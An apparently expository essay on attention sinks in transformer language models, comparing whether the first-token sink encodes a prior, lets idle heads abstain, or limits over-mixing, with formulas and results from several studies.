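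The marker's share measures the strength of the prior, not its content. In this task the content is trivial because the prior treats all tokens alike, but the same algebra works for an uneven prior in which each token $m$ has its own pseudo-count $\alpha_m$. If $A$ is the sum of the pseudo-counts, the share becomes $A/(A+N)$, and the value vector of BOS has to hold the proportions $\alpha_m/A$. Two models with the same $A$ would therefore have identical sink shares even if one model's prior gave a certain word a probability of 0.9 and the other's gave it 0.1. The difference would appear only in their value vectors.

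### What the trained models did

To see whether training produces this circuit, D'Angelo and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The first was the constructed circuit itself, with nearly all its weights set by hand. The second was a simplified transformer with the same structure, which they trained. It has no feed-forward layers, and it appends each attention head's output to a token's vector instead of adding it, so nothing gets overwritten. The third was a standard two-layer transformer. Training ran for a million steps and scored only the prediction after the final token.

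With BOS and $\alpha = 1$, the construction came close to the best possible prediction at every sequence length, even at $\beta = 100$, where only exact matches count. The trained transformers did about as well. In the one whose attention is plotted, the last token attended to the exact matches and to BOS, as the theory predicts. If all pairs were equally common, a sequence of 64 tokens would contain about 2.4 matches, for which the formula gives a BOS share of 0.67. This share falls as matches accumulate because only the BOS score is fixed, although the paper describes BOS as receiving "a fixed share".

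Without BOS, the construction at $\beta = 100$ reduces to plain counting and does badly on short sequences. It recovers with a smaller $\beta$, because positions where only one of the two tokens matches then count a little and serve as pseudo-counts. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for a suitable $\beta$, under which each matching token multiplies a position's weight by about 7.7 in a sequence of 64 tokens and about 85 in one of 1,024. The transformers they trained without BOS also spread their attention over partial matches and came close to the best prediction.

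The models with a BOS token put much of the prior's weight on it, but the models without one learned the same task, with the same prior, about equally well. A low sink share is therefore not evidence of a weak prior.

The harder version of the task uses a hierarchical prior. The probabilities after the pair (A, B) resemble the probabilities after B alone, which in turn resemble the overall frequencies of the tokens, so a position where only the most recent token matches now provides evidence. The trained models and the construction, which has only two trainable numbers, one for each place in the pair, both beat add-alpha smoothing at every fixed $\alpha$ that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. The trained models gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one, which fits the prior. They also attended to partial matches even when BOS was present.

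The formula for the share becomes inaccurate when partial matches also receive substantial weight. Suppose BOS still counts as five exact matches, as it would for $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 5$, but each agreeing token multiplies a position's weight by only 7.7. A sequence of 64 tokens would have, on average, about 2.4 exact matches, 20 positions where one token agrees and 39 where neither does. Together these positions weigh as much as 5.6 exact matches, which lowers the BOS share from 0.67 to 0.47. Counting only the exact matches would then give an estimate of 0.43 for $\alpha$ instead of 1.

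There are other reasons to be cautious about the training experiments. D'Angelo and colleagues did not let the models learn a vector for BOS but fixed it to the neutral one from their construction, which guarantees much of what the interpretation requires. The trained model without BOS whose weights they display started with copying heads already in place in its first layer. For the independent prior, they used only $\alpha = 1$ and plotted the attention from the last token of a single sequence. The experiments therefore don't show that the share follows the formula as matches accumulate, or that it changes when the training data have a different prior. The plots of attention inside standard transformers come from the hierarchical task, where the simple formula doesn't hold.

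Accurate predictions don't show where a model stores its prior. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same add-alpha formula for cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The paper's trained two-layer transformers came within 0.005 nats of the best possible predictor on random rules they had not seen. This is good evidence that the models learned the prior, but not that a marker holds it, since models without BOS can also predict well.

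### Why the first few predictions need a marker

A simpler task gives stronger evidence that a marker can be necessary. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers to predict the next flip of a coin. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. The details of the architecture and training hardly mattered with BOS, but two-layer and five-layer models failed to fit the first few positions even approximately without it.

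The pseudo-count formula helps explain why the trouble is at the start. For a bag of very many coins with evenly spaced biases, the best prediction after $k$ heads in $\ell$ flips is $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$, which is add-alpha smoothing with $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 2$. If BOS supplied the two pseudo-counts, its share would be two thirds after one flip, a sixth after ten and 2% after 98.

Without a BOS marker, the transformers in this study have to make the same prediction after one head as after ten in a row, although the best prediction of another head is 2/3 after one and 11/12 after ten. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position but leaves the value vectors alone. If every token so far is a head, all the value vectors are the same, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. This holds in every layer, so the prediction can't depend on the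 length of the run. Adding BOS allows different predictions because its value vector is different and its share of the attention shrinks as the run gets longer.

Riechers and colleagues similarly attribute the benefit to BOS serving as an attention sink with its own value vector, which eases the conflict between good early predictions and good late ones. They offer this as an interpretation, and their evidence is the quality of the predictions, not a measurement of BOS's share of attention.

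### The same formula without a prior

A sink share can follow the curve $c/(c+N)$ for reasons unrelated to a prior. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), Golkar, Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers to count the ones in each of four bracketed regions of a string. The string had 512 symbols, each a zero, a one or a square bracket.

In the best model, the head that produces the answer attends only to BOS and to the ones in the relevant region. Without BOS, the head would give each of the $n$ identical tokens a weight of $1/n$, and their average would be the same for every $n$. With BOS included, its share is $c/(c+n)$, where $c$ is the weight of BOS relative to a single one, and the rest of the network can turn that share into a count. This is the share formula with $c$ in place of $\alpha V$, but $c$ is a fixed weight that makes the count recoverable, not a belief about how many ones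 to expect. Measurements of the share at many values of $n$ would fit the formula perfectly and yield an $\alpha$, but that $\alpha$ would not measure a prior.

Models trained without BOS relied on other constants. One used the closing brackets, whose value vectors were almost identical to those of BOS in the best model. This worked because the training inputs always had four regions. With three regions the constant is a quarter smaller, so by the same formula 30 ones produce the share that 40 ones produced in training. The model failed when Golkar and colleagues changed the number of regions. Another model used the zeros, which make up about half of any string. It still worked with a different number of regions but failed when the strings were shorter. All these models did well on inputs like those in training. The choice of sink therefore shows which quantities the models learned to treat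 as constant because they never varied in the data, but this is a different kind of learned assumption from a Dirichlet prior.

Ordinary tokens can also absorb attention, as the marker does. In *Sparse attention 5* (January 2026), Liu trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of tokens drawn independently from a fixed list of 100, some far more common than others. Earlier tokens don't help predict the next one in this task, so the best prediction is always the overall token frequencies. Under the pseudo-count reading, the prior is infinitely strong and BOS should get all the attention. But frequent tokens also absorbed attention in the trained models, and they became the sinks when Liu removed BOS.

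In the same models, the rare tokens lay closer to BOS in the space of token vectors, and Liu infers from this that rare tokens receive more attention than frequent ones. That conflicts with the attention maps, and the post does not resolve the conflict. The experiment is also very small, with only two-dimensional token vectors. Still, it shows that the share on BOS can understate the attention that goes to tokens that contribute nothing, and that a word can attract attention merely because it is common.

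### Language models trained on real text

Applying the formula to a language model requires knowing what counts as a match and how many outcomes the prior covers. It also requires finding the head that does the counting and checking that the value vector of BOS holds the prior's prediction. The researchers knew all of this in the Markov task because they chose the data and built the circuit, but nobody knows it for a large language model. Under the formula, the average BOS share of almost 80% in Llama 405B would imply a prior worth four times the number of matches, but that average includes heads with many different functions, and a head that simply attends to the previous token has no matches to count.

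Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is small in LLaMA3-8B. This is a difficulty for the view, because the first token can't add much of a prediction of its own. Attention to it might still move the prediction towards a prior. A standard transformer adds each head's output to the existing vector of the token being processed, which may already encode how common the possible next words are. Attention to a sink with a near-zero value vector weakens the evidence from the matches, so those frequencies have more influence on the prediction. But this prior would not be in BOS. The formula would not recover the prior's strength either, because the head's output would now feed into scores for the next token instead of being a set of probabilities.

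D'Angelo and colleagues leave natural text to future work, and no published study appears to have tested the share formula in a model trained on it. The closest evidence is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. Oskin (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attended while the model read passages from four novels. The model seems to have part of the circuit. Some heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token and copy from them, and they give more weight to an occurrence if the tokens before it also match those before the current token. In 101 of the 107 heads with a clear preference for such matches, the preference grew at least 1.5-fold with the length of the match. This resembles the soft matching that transformers learned on Markov chains.

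About 60% of all attention in the model went to sinks, which Oskin defines broadly to include BOS, newlines, the first 64 positions of each passage and any other token that takes more than 5% of the attention. He interprets this as heads abstaining when they have nothing to retrieve, and did not test whether the sink supplies a prior. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a related circuit, which lets a model pick up an unusual rule of addition from examples. Many heads in that circuit attend to BOS, but mostly at positions that play no causal part in the task. This fits abstention better than pseudo-counts, because a prior would matter most at the position where the model makes its prediction.

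A direct test looks feasible. The formula implies that $N \cdot s/(1-s)$ is constant, so one could count the matches for each token in Mistral's copying heads and see whether that product stays the same as matches accumulate. Given the counting models, a constant product would not be enough. One would also have to check which words the value vector of BOS favours, and whether further training on more predictable text lowers the constant. A head that used the sink only to switch itself off might also attend to it less once matches appeared, but the sink's value vector would then favour no particular words.

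## The view that the marker absorbs attention a head does not need

Oskin interprets the sinks in Mistral 7B as places heads attend to when they have nothing to retrieve, an idea older than the term "attention sink". Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. Many heads do a job that applies to only a few tokens, such as linking an object to its verb. For every other token, the weight has to go somewhere harmless, such as a marker that carries little information. On this view, a high sink share shows that the head is idle at that token and does not measure a prior.

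### The "no-op" in BERT

Clark and colleagues proposed this explanation for the heavy attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers. They found that more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and to the other [SEP]. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that [SEP] collects information about a whole passage for other heads to read, because [SEP] should then attend broadly to the passage.

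Individual heads support this view more directly. In layer 8, head 10 links direct objects to their verbs. When Clark and colleagues took the word with the most attention as the head's prediction, it was the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. Words other than nouns have no such link, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They also noted that [SEP] is in every input and that BERT's training hides other tokens but never [SEP], which may be why the model treats it differently.

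Clark and colleagues then tested how much this attention matters by computing the gradient of BERT's training loss, the rate at which the loss changes as each attention weight changes. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's output.

That conclusion is a little too strong. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the head's output for token $i$, then the gradient for a single weight is

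$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

A very small gradient for [SEP] suggests that its value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. But the attention weights can't change one at a time, because they sum to one. Moving a small amount $\delta$ of attention from [SEP] to word $j$ changes the loss by about $\delta\, g_i \cdot (v_j - v_{\text{SEP}})$, which can be large even if $g_i \cdot v_{\text{SEP}}$ is zero. The test therefore shows that the vector [SEP] supplies is unimportant, but not whether it matters that [SEP] keeps attention away from the words.

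### When the first tokens leave the cache

Evidence on that point came from an engineering problem. A model that writes text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a very long conversation, this cache outgrows the available memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the obvious remedy, keeping only the most recent tokens, can fail badly once the first few tokens drop out.

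Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

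Xiao and colleagues explain the failure through the softmax denominator. The sink usually supplies most of it, so deleting the sink multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the sink's share of the attention. When $s = 0.8$, the remaining weights become five times as large. Heads that had added almost nothing then add large vectors to every token.

The damage varied widely between models. Xiao and colleagues ran four others on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 2,048 tokens (4,096 for Llama-2-7B), and recorded these perplexities:

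| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia became clearly worse without their first tokens but still worked. Only Llama-2-7B benefited from keeping more than one initial token. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which developers added the BOS token before cutting the text into pieces, so most pieces began with an arbitrary token. Their remedy, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens and remained stable over four million tokens.

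The experiment shows that a model can depend on its sink, but not which property of the sink matters. Deleting a token from the cache removes both its term in the softmax denominator and its value vector. The collapse could come from the inflated weights on other tokens, or from the loss of a vector that the rest of the network had learned to use.

### What the sink adds to a head's output

One can separate these two effects by writing out a head's output. With the sink share $s$ and the rescaled weights $b_j$ from the entropy identity, it is

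$$o_i = s\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-s)\,r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_j b_j v_j$$

The vector $r_i$ is what the head would have produced without the sink. Suppose it has length 1:

| Sink share | Length of the sink's value vector | Length of the sink's part | Length of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the sink has a share of 0.8 and a very short value vector, its part of the output is only a twenty-fifth as long as the part from the words. The sink adds almost nothing itself, but it scales down everything else by a factor of five. The head is still active, since the words determine nearly all of the output's direction and a fifth of a long vector can matter. At a share of 0.99, the whole output has a length of at most 0.02, so the head adds very little.

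The short value vector that Gu and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B is typical of sinks. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, also found a short value vector for BOS in Llama 3.1 8B, even though BOS has by far the longest internal representation in nearly every layer. A long representation can produce a short value vector because each layer rescales its inputs before it computes keys and values, and the learned value matrix can then shrink vectors that point in BOS's direction.

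Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to measure attention in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. By this measure, BERT's special tokens receive little attention, even though the raw weights on them are high.

If the sink's value vector is not short, the sink adds a substantial vector to the head's output. In a model with a causal mask, BOS can attend only to itself, so its value vector in any given head is identical for every text. If the sink's share of attention, $s$, is also roughly constant from token to token, $s\,v_{\text{sink}}$ is a constant bias in the engineering sense. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that sinks work this way. It found that massive activations, the extremely large values in a few coordinates of certain tokens'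 representations, stay nearly the same whatever the input. The tokens that carry them attract concentrated attention and so add an implicit bias term to the output.

A sink with a long value vector therefore affects the head's output, though its contribution carries no information about the particular text. But if the sink's share of attention $s$ varies, later layers can use it to measure how much relevant material the head found, as in Golkar and colleagues' counting models. A high share could mean that the head is idle, that it adds a constant bias or that it provides a signal of this kind. Distinguishing these requires both the length of the value vector and the variation in $s$.

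### Dormant heads in a toy task

Guo and colleagues designed a task in which they knew when a head should be idle. In Bigram-Backcopy, each sequence begins with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "h" followed by "t" is followed by "h".

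The transformer in this experiment had one layer, with a single attention head and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network can handle ordinary characters without the head because it sees the current character, but copying requires the head because the character to copy is one position back. In the trained model, triggers attended to the preceding character and all other characters attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence.

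Guo and colleagues tested this division of labour by setting each component's output to zero in turn. Without the head, predictions after a trigger became worse than random guesses, while predictions after other characters were as good as before. Without the feed-forward network, the model still copied after triggers much better than chance, but its other predictions fell to nearly random. Guo and colleagues call a head active where it adds substantially to the output and dormant where it adds very little.

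A simplified version of the model shows why the sink forms. Take an ordinary character whose successors have probabilities $p$. The feed-forward network supplies $\ln p$, which softmax would turn back into exactly $p$. The head's output is then added to it:

$$z = \ln p + s\,v_{\text{BOS}} + (1-s)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the average value vector of the other characters, so it depends on which characters happen to have appeared. Since $\ln p$ was already right, $r$ can only make the prediction worse, and the model can suppress it by raising $s$, the share of attention on BOS. If BOS has a score of $\kappa$ and the $M$ other characters have scores of zero, then $s = e^{\kappa}/(e^{\kappa}+M)$. With 30 other characters, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 raises $s$ from 0.03 to 0.93.

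The sink's value vector could also produce the right answer by exactly cancelling the other tokens' contribution, and Guo and colleagues prove that such solutions are optimal even when the sink receives a low share of attention. Their proof treats the counts of each character as fixed, but in real sequences the counts change, and a fixed vector can cancel only their average effect. This may be why the trained models settle on a high share instead, though Guo and colleagues also describe how a high share and a short value vector reinforce each other during training.

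The equation also shows how closely this view resembles the one about priors. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, a BOS value vector with equal coordinates supplies the pseudo-counts. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, such a vector adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The same attention pattern and kind of vector therefore express a prior in the first network and nothing in the second, because the first network's head outputs probabilities directly, while the second's output still has to pass through softmax.

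Entropy doesn't depend on which token gets the most attention, so it can be equally low in both states of this head, even though the head determines the prediction after a trigger and barely affects it elsewhere. The sink share distinguishes the two states. A word can therefore have low entropy in a head that barely affects the prediction, which is another problem with treating low entropy as a sign of over-learned words.

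### A head that is active on code

The toy task suggests comparing a head's sink share across different kinds of text in a real model. Guo and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B with code from GitHub and articles from Wikipedia. Head 25 in layer 16 put most of its attention on the sink on the Wikipedia articles, but not on the code. When they set the head's output to zero, the loss rose significantly on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia.

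This is the best evidence that sink share can reveal something specific that a model has learned. Llama acquired a head for code from its training data without being designed to, and comparing attention weights was enough to find it. The evidence is also stronger than a gradient or an attention map, because removing the head directly tested its effect on predictions.

This evidence comes from one head, which Guo and colleagues chose because its behaviour is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads depend on context in a similar way, but that the conditions for their activity may be subtler. Their attention maps for this head come from three samples of each kind of text. Code also differs from encyclopedia articles in many ways, including indentation, punctuation and repeated names. The share shows that the head responds to something in code, but not which feature it responds to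 or what it does with that feature.

A low share on one kind of text suggests that a head is specialised, but a high share on a single text is little evidence of what the head can do. Guo and colleagues tracked layer 24 of the OLMo 7B model during training, measuring its attention on one prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." For most of training, the first token and the full stops together received 90% to 100% of the attention, averaged over the heads. This doesn't show that the layer is nearly useless, because Llama's code head would look just as inactive on a sentence about the weather.

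An average over a text can similarly hide how a head behaves at individual tokens. An average share of 0.8 could mean that the head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink at every token, or that it puts all of its attention on the sink at four tokens out of five and all of it on relevant words at the fifth. BERT's head for direct objects resembles the second case, because most words in a sentence are not direct objects. Finding such a head requires looking at the share token by token.

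The same comparison could help in studying dataset bias. If a head in a hate-speech detector were dormant on most posts but active on those that name a social group, that difference would suggest a specialised response to group names. The response might not be harmful, since a detector may need to recognise group names to distinguish an attack on a group from an insult aimed at nobody in particular. Researchers would therefore need to remove the head, as Guo and colleagues did, and check whether the detector wrongly flagged fewer posts.

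### Giving heads another way to abstain

If heads use the sink because their weights must sum to one, then a head whose weights can all be close to zero should not need a sink. Guo and colleagues tested this in their toy task by replacing softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that all of a head's weights can be zero. The model reached the best possible loss within 200 training steps, and its attention to BOS stayed at zero. Gu and colleagues similarly found that replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, prevented sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters.

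A smaller change keeps softmax but adds a constant to the denominator. Evan Miller proposed it in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_l e^{x_{il}}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$. The weights can now sum to less than one. If 100 tokens all have scores of −10, their weights sum to less than 0.005, and the head's output is close to zero. The formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value vectors are all zeros.

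Xiao and colleagues trained three language models with 160 million parameters each to compare this with other arrangements. One used standard softmax, one used Miller's formula, and one had an extra token with a learned vector at the start of every training text. The table gives their perplexities on a book when the cache holds 1,024 tokens, including different numbers from the start of the input:

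| Model | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Miller's formula | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token worked as the view predicts. Once the cache held it, the model needed no other first token, and the attention maps showed less attention to the ordinary tokens that followed. The models with and without the token had about the same accuracy on seven standard tests. But the experiment only moved the sink to a dedicated token and did not remove the heads' need for a sink.

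Miller's formula did worse than the simple version of the view predicts, because the model still relied on its first tokens despite having a built-in way to abstain. One possible reason is that the formula's constant acts like an imaginary token with a fixed score of zero. For the constant to take 90% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, every real token would need a score of about −9.1. It may be easier to train a head to give one token a score of 9.1 and leave the others near zero. The heads might also have been using the sink as a constant bias, which an imaginary token with a zero value vector can't supply. The learned token has both an adjustable key and a value vector, so its success fits either explanation.

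OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, address the first problem but not the second. They replace the constant 1 with $e^{b}$, where each head learns its own $b$. With $b$ at 9.1, a head can abstain without pushing any other score down, but the term still has no value vector. The use of this design in a production model suggests that the developers found it helpful. It doesn't by itself show that the sink on the first token disappears, or how much of the head's unneeded attention the learned score takes.

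A head that can see only some of the tokens still needs a way to abstain. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 109 billion parameters in which a small selector picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query, and the heads attend only to those. One of the 16 is always the most recent block. Nothing forces the selector to include the first block, but it gives that block a high probability in every layer and head. In the two layers whose attention the paper plots, all eight sampled heads put a substantial part of their attention on the first token.

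The abstention view predicts this result, because the weights on the selected tokens still sum to one. The result also counts against the idea that heads need a sink only to suppress thousands of irrelevant tokens, since the selector has already removed most of them. But the evidence is not entirely independent, because Lai and colleagues train the selector to imitate the heads' own attention and begin with a period of full attention, when the sinks could already have formed.

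The largest reported effect comes from gated attention, which leaves softmax alone and lets the model turn down a head's output afterwards. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, write the gate as

$$\tilde{o}_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i$$

where $x_i$ is the current token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the output. The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate is multiplied by its own number. If all the numbers are near zero, the head adds nothing, wherever its attention goes. According to Kim and colleagues, the experiment that introduced this gate found that it cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and Alibaba has since used it in Qwen3-Next.

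We would expect that if sinks mainly silence heads. But Kim and colleagues show that the gate also reduces the training signal that reaches the value vectors of heavily attended tokens, which may hinder sinks from forming whether or not heads have a use for them. In a trained model with a billion parameters, they found that the gate kept 74% of the variation in the attention output along directions closely tied to sinks and 94.5% along directions only weakly tied to them, after correcting for overall scale. When they replaced the gate's separate numbers with a single average for each token, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore does more than turn a whole layer up or down, which is consistent with switching individual heads off. But the measurement covers whole layers, so it can't distinguish that from a finer adjustment within each head.

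These designs change what a low sink share means. In a model with standard softmax, it suggests that a head is attending to something else. In a gated model, a head can spread its attention over ordinary words while the gate discards the result, so telling whether the head is active requires the gate's values. In gpt-oss, the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and a sink share calculated only from the first token's weights omits the remainder, which is attention not assigned to any token.

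## The view that the marker limits mixing between tokens

On the idle-head view, a head attends to the sink because it has nothing useful to add. Barbero and colleagues argue that this also protects the whole network from mixing tokens too much. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and they think it can easily move too much when a deep network processes a long text. If so, the sink share reflects how much mixing the model has to prevent, which depends more on the model's depth and the length of its texts than on their content.

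### How repeated averaging makes tokens alike

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the problem to mixing paint. A few brush strokes leave swirls of separate colours, but enough strokes turn the whole palette one colour. Attention similarly averages vectors from the text, and does so again in every layer. Barbero and colleagues call the harmful result over-mixing. The tokens' representations become so alike that later layers can hardly distinguish them, and a small change to one token spreads to the others.

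Transformers are partly protected from this mixing because each layer adds the head's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers 1 and 3 instead of vectors, and each divides its attention evenly between the two. The head's output is their average, 2, so after one layer the numbers are 3 and 5. After five layers they are 63 and 65. The difference is still 2, but it is now very small relative to the numbers, and only the relative difference matters because each layer rescales its inputs.

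If a sink with a value of zero takes 0.8 of each token's attention, the head's output falls to a fifth of the average, and after five layers the numbers are 3.98 and 5.98. The larger is 50% above the smaller, compared with 3% without the sink. The sink also limits how much a change to one token affects the other. Raising the first token's starting number by 1 raises the second token's final number by 15.5 without the sink and by 0.74 with it.

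### The sensitivity bound

Barbero and colleagues extend this second calculation to any number of tokens, heads and layers. Let $x_i^{(0)}$ be token $i$'s vector at the start and $x_j^{(L)}$ token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers. The derivative of one with respect to the other measures how strongly a small change at token $i$ affects token $j$, and it has an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 i}, \qquad \bar a^{(\ell)}_{jk} = \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} + \delta_{jk}$$

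The sum runs over every path the change could take. In each layer, the change either stays at its token or moves to a token that attends to that one. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. Each step's weight is the attention weight summed over the heads, plus $\delta_{jk}$, which is 1 if the change stays at its token and 0 otherwise. (The published theorem divides that 1 by the number of heads, but the proof gives 1.) The constant $C$ accounts for how much the rest of a layer can amplify a change.

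Since BOS attends only to itself, a change to a later token cannot spread through it. Attention on BOS therefore leaves less weight for the paths between words. Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads, and in models trained on longer texts.

The bound is extremely loose, so it indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. If every head in Llama 405B, which has 126 layers of 128 heads, gave BOS 0.8 of its attention, the bound summed over all starting tokens would exceed $10^{179}$ even with $C = 1$. The prediction about length also depends on the result that softmax attention flattens as texts grow much longer. Without a sink, the sum of the bound over starting tokens is the same for any length, because each head's weights sum to one.

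### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues took a passage about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best". They ran both versions through Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and measured how much the tokens' representations changed. Without BOS, the change spread much further and the attention maps were smoother. When they asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers, the representations stayed further from their average with BOS than without it.

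These results agree with the prediction, but deleting BOS has other effects besides increasing mixing. The streaming experiments showed that losing a sink can inflate the heads' outputs until a model fails, and changing a word may well affect a failing model more. The word test also used only one pair of passages.

### Larger models and longer texts

Barbero and colleagues then compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. They counted a head as a strong sink if its average attention to BOS exceeded 0.8. The last column is derived from their figures.

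| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Strong sinks | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

The claim that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to BOS appears to come from this count of heads. The paper's introduction describes the figure as a share of attention, but refers to the section with these measurements. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, also gives it as a proportion of heads. If 78.29% of heads exceed 0.8, the average share could be between 0.63 and 0.96. Under the pseudo-count formula, that range would imply a prior worth between 1.7 and 22 times the number of matches, rather than exactly four.

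The proportion of heads that form strong sinks rises with model size, as predicted. But larger models do not have fewer heads available for mixing, since the number of non-sink heads per layer is about the same in the two smaller models and higher in the largest. Larger models have many more heads in total, and most of the extra ones form sinks. The idle-head view would also predict this if larger models have more specialised heads, each useful for fewer tokens. The number of non-sink heads is only a rough guide to mixing, because larger models also have longer vectors, which one head may change less.

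In a more controlled experiment, Barbero and colleagues varied the length of the training texts. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with the same number of tokens in every training step. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and became more common with longer texts until the trend levelled off. This supports their prediction, although other researchers have found that training only on long contexts reduces sinks. The idle-head view also fits the increase, because a head has more irrelevant tokens to suppress in a longer text.

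Input size had the opposite effect in Bismuth's study of GRIT, a transformer that processes molecules as graphs of atoms. The proportion of heads sharing a sink was 0.238 when he trained it on the smallest quarter of the molecules in one dataset, and 0.045 when he trained it on the largest quarter. On another dataset, replacing GRIT's scoring function with the usual dot product raised the proportion from 0.090 to 0.680. Larger inputs therefore don't produce sinks in every architecture. But these ten-layer models showed little over-mixing, so the result doesn't refute the idea that sinks help where over-mixing is a problem.

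### Training with and without the marker

If a sink only has to keep attention away from other tokens, any token in first position should work. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models of the same small size on 30 billion tokens, packing documents in different ways into pieces of 2,048 tokens. Some models used an ordinary causal mask, which lets a token attend to earlier documents in the same piece, while others used a document mask, which prevents this. A head counts as a sink here if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3.

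| Mask | BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal | Always first | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document | None | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document | Before each document | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Document | Before each document | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
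| Document | Always first | BOS and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document | Always first | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

With the causal mask, the model trained without BOS formed a somewhat weaker sink on whatever token came first, and its predictions were about as good. The model trained with BOS always at the front lost its sink when BOS was missing, and its perplexity rose from about 15 to 1,900. It had learned to rely on BOS rather than on the first position. Every training text began with BOS, so nothing in training required it to learn an alternative.

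The model trained with BOS before each document had to learn a sink that works without BOS, because many of its training pieces began in the middle of a document. When BOS was removed, it kept a sink in half its heads and lost almost no accuracy. The same difference in training might explain why removing BOS nearly abolished the sink in Mistral but not in Llama. In these models, the dependence on BOS reveals how the developers formatted the training text, but not what the text was about.

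The losses also raise a doubt about how much the sinks help. Among the models with a document mask, one had sinks in 28% of its heads and another in 91%, yet both had a loss of 2.67. If over-mixing harmed predictions at this scale, the model with fewer sinks should have done worse. That model may be too small for over-mixing to matter, or its heads may limit mixing in another way.

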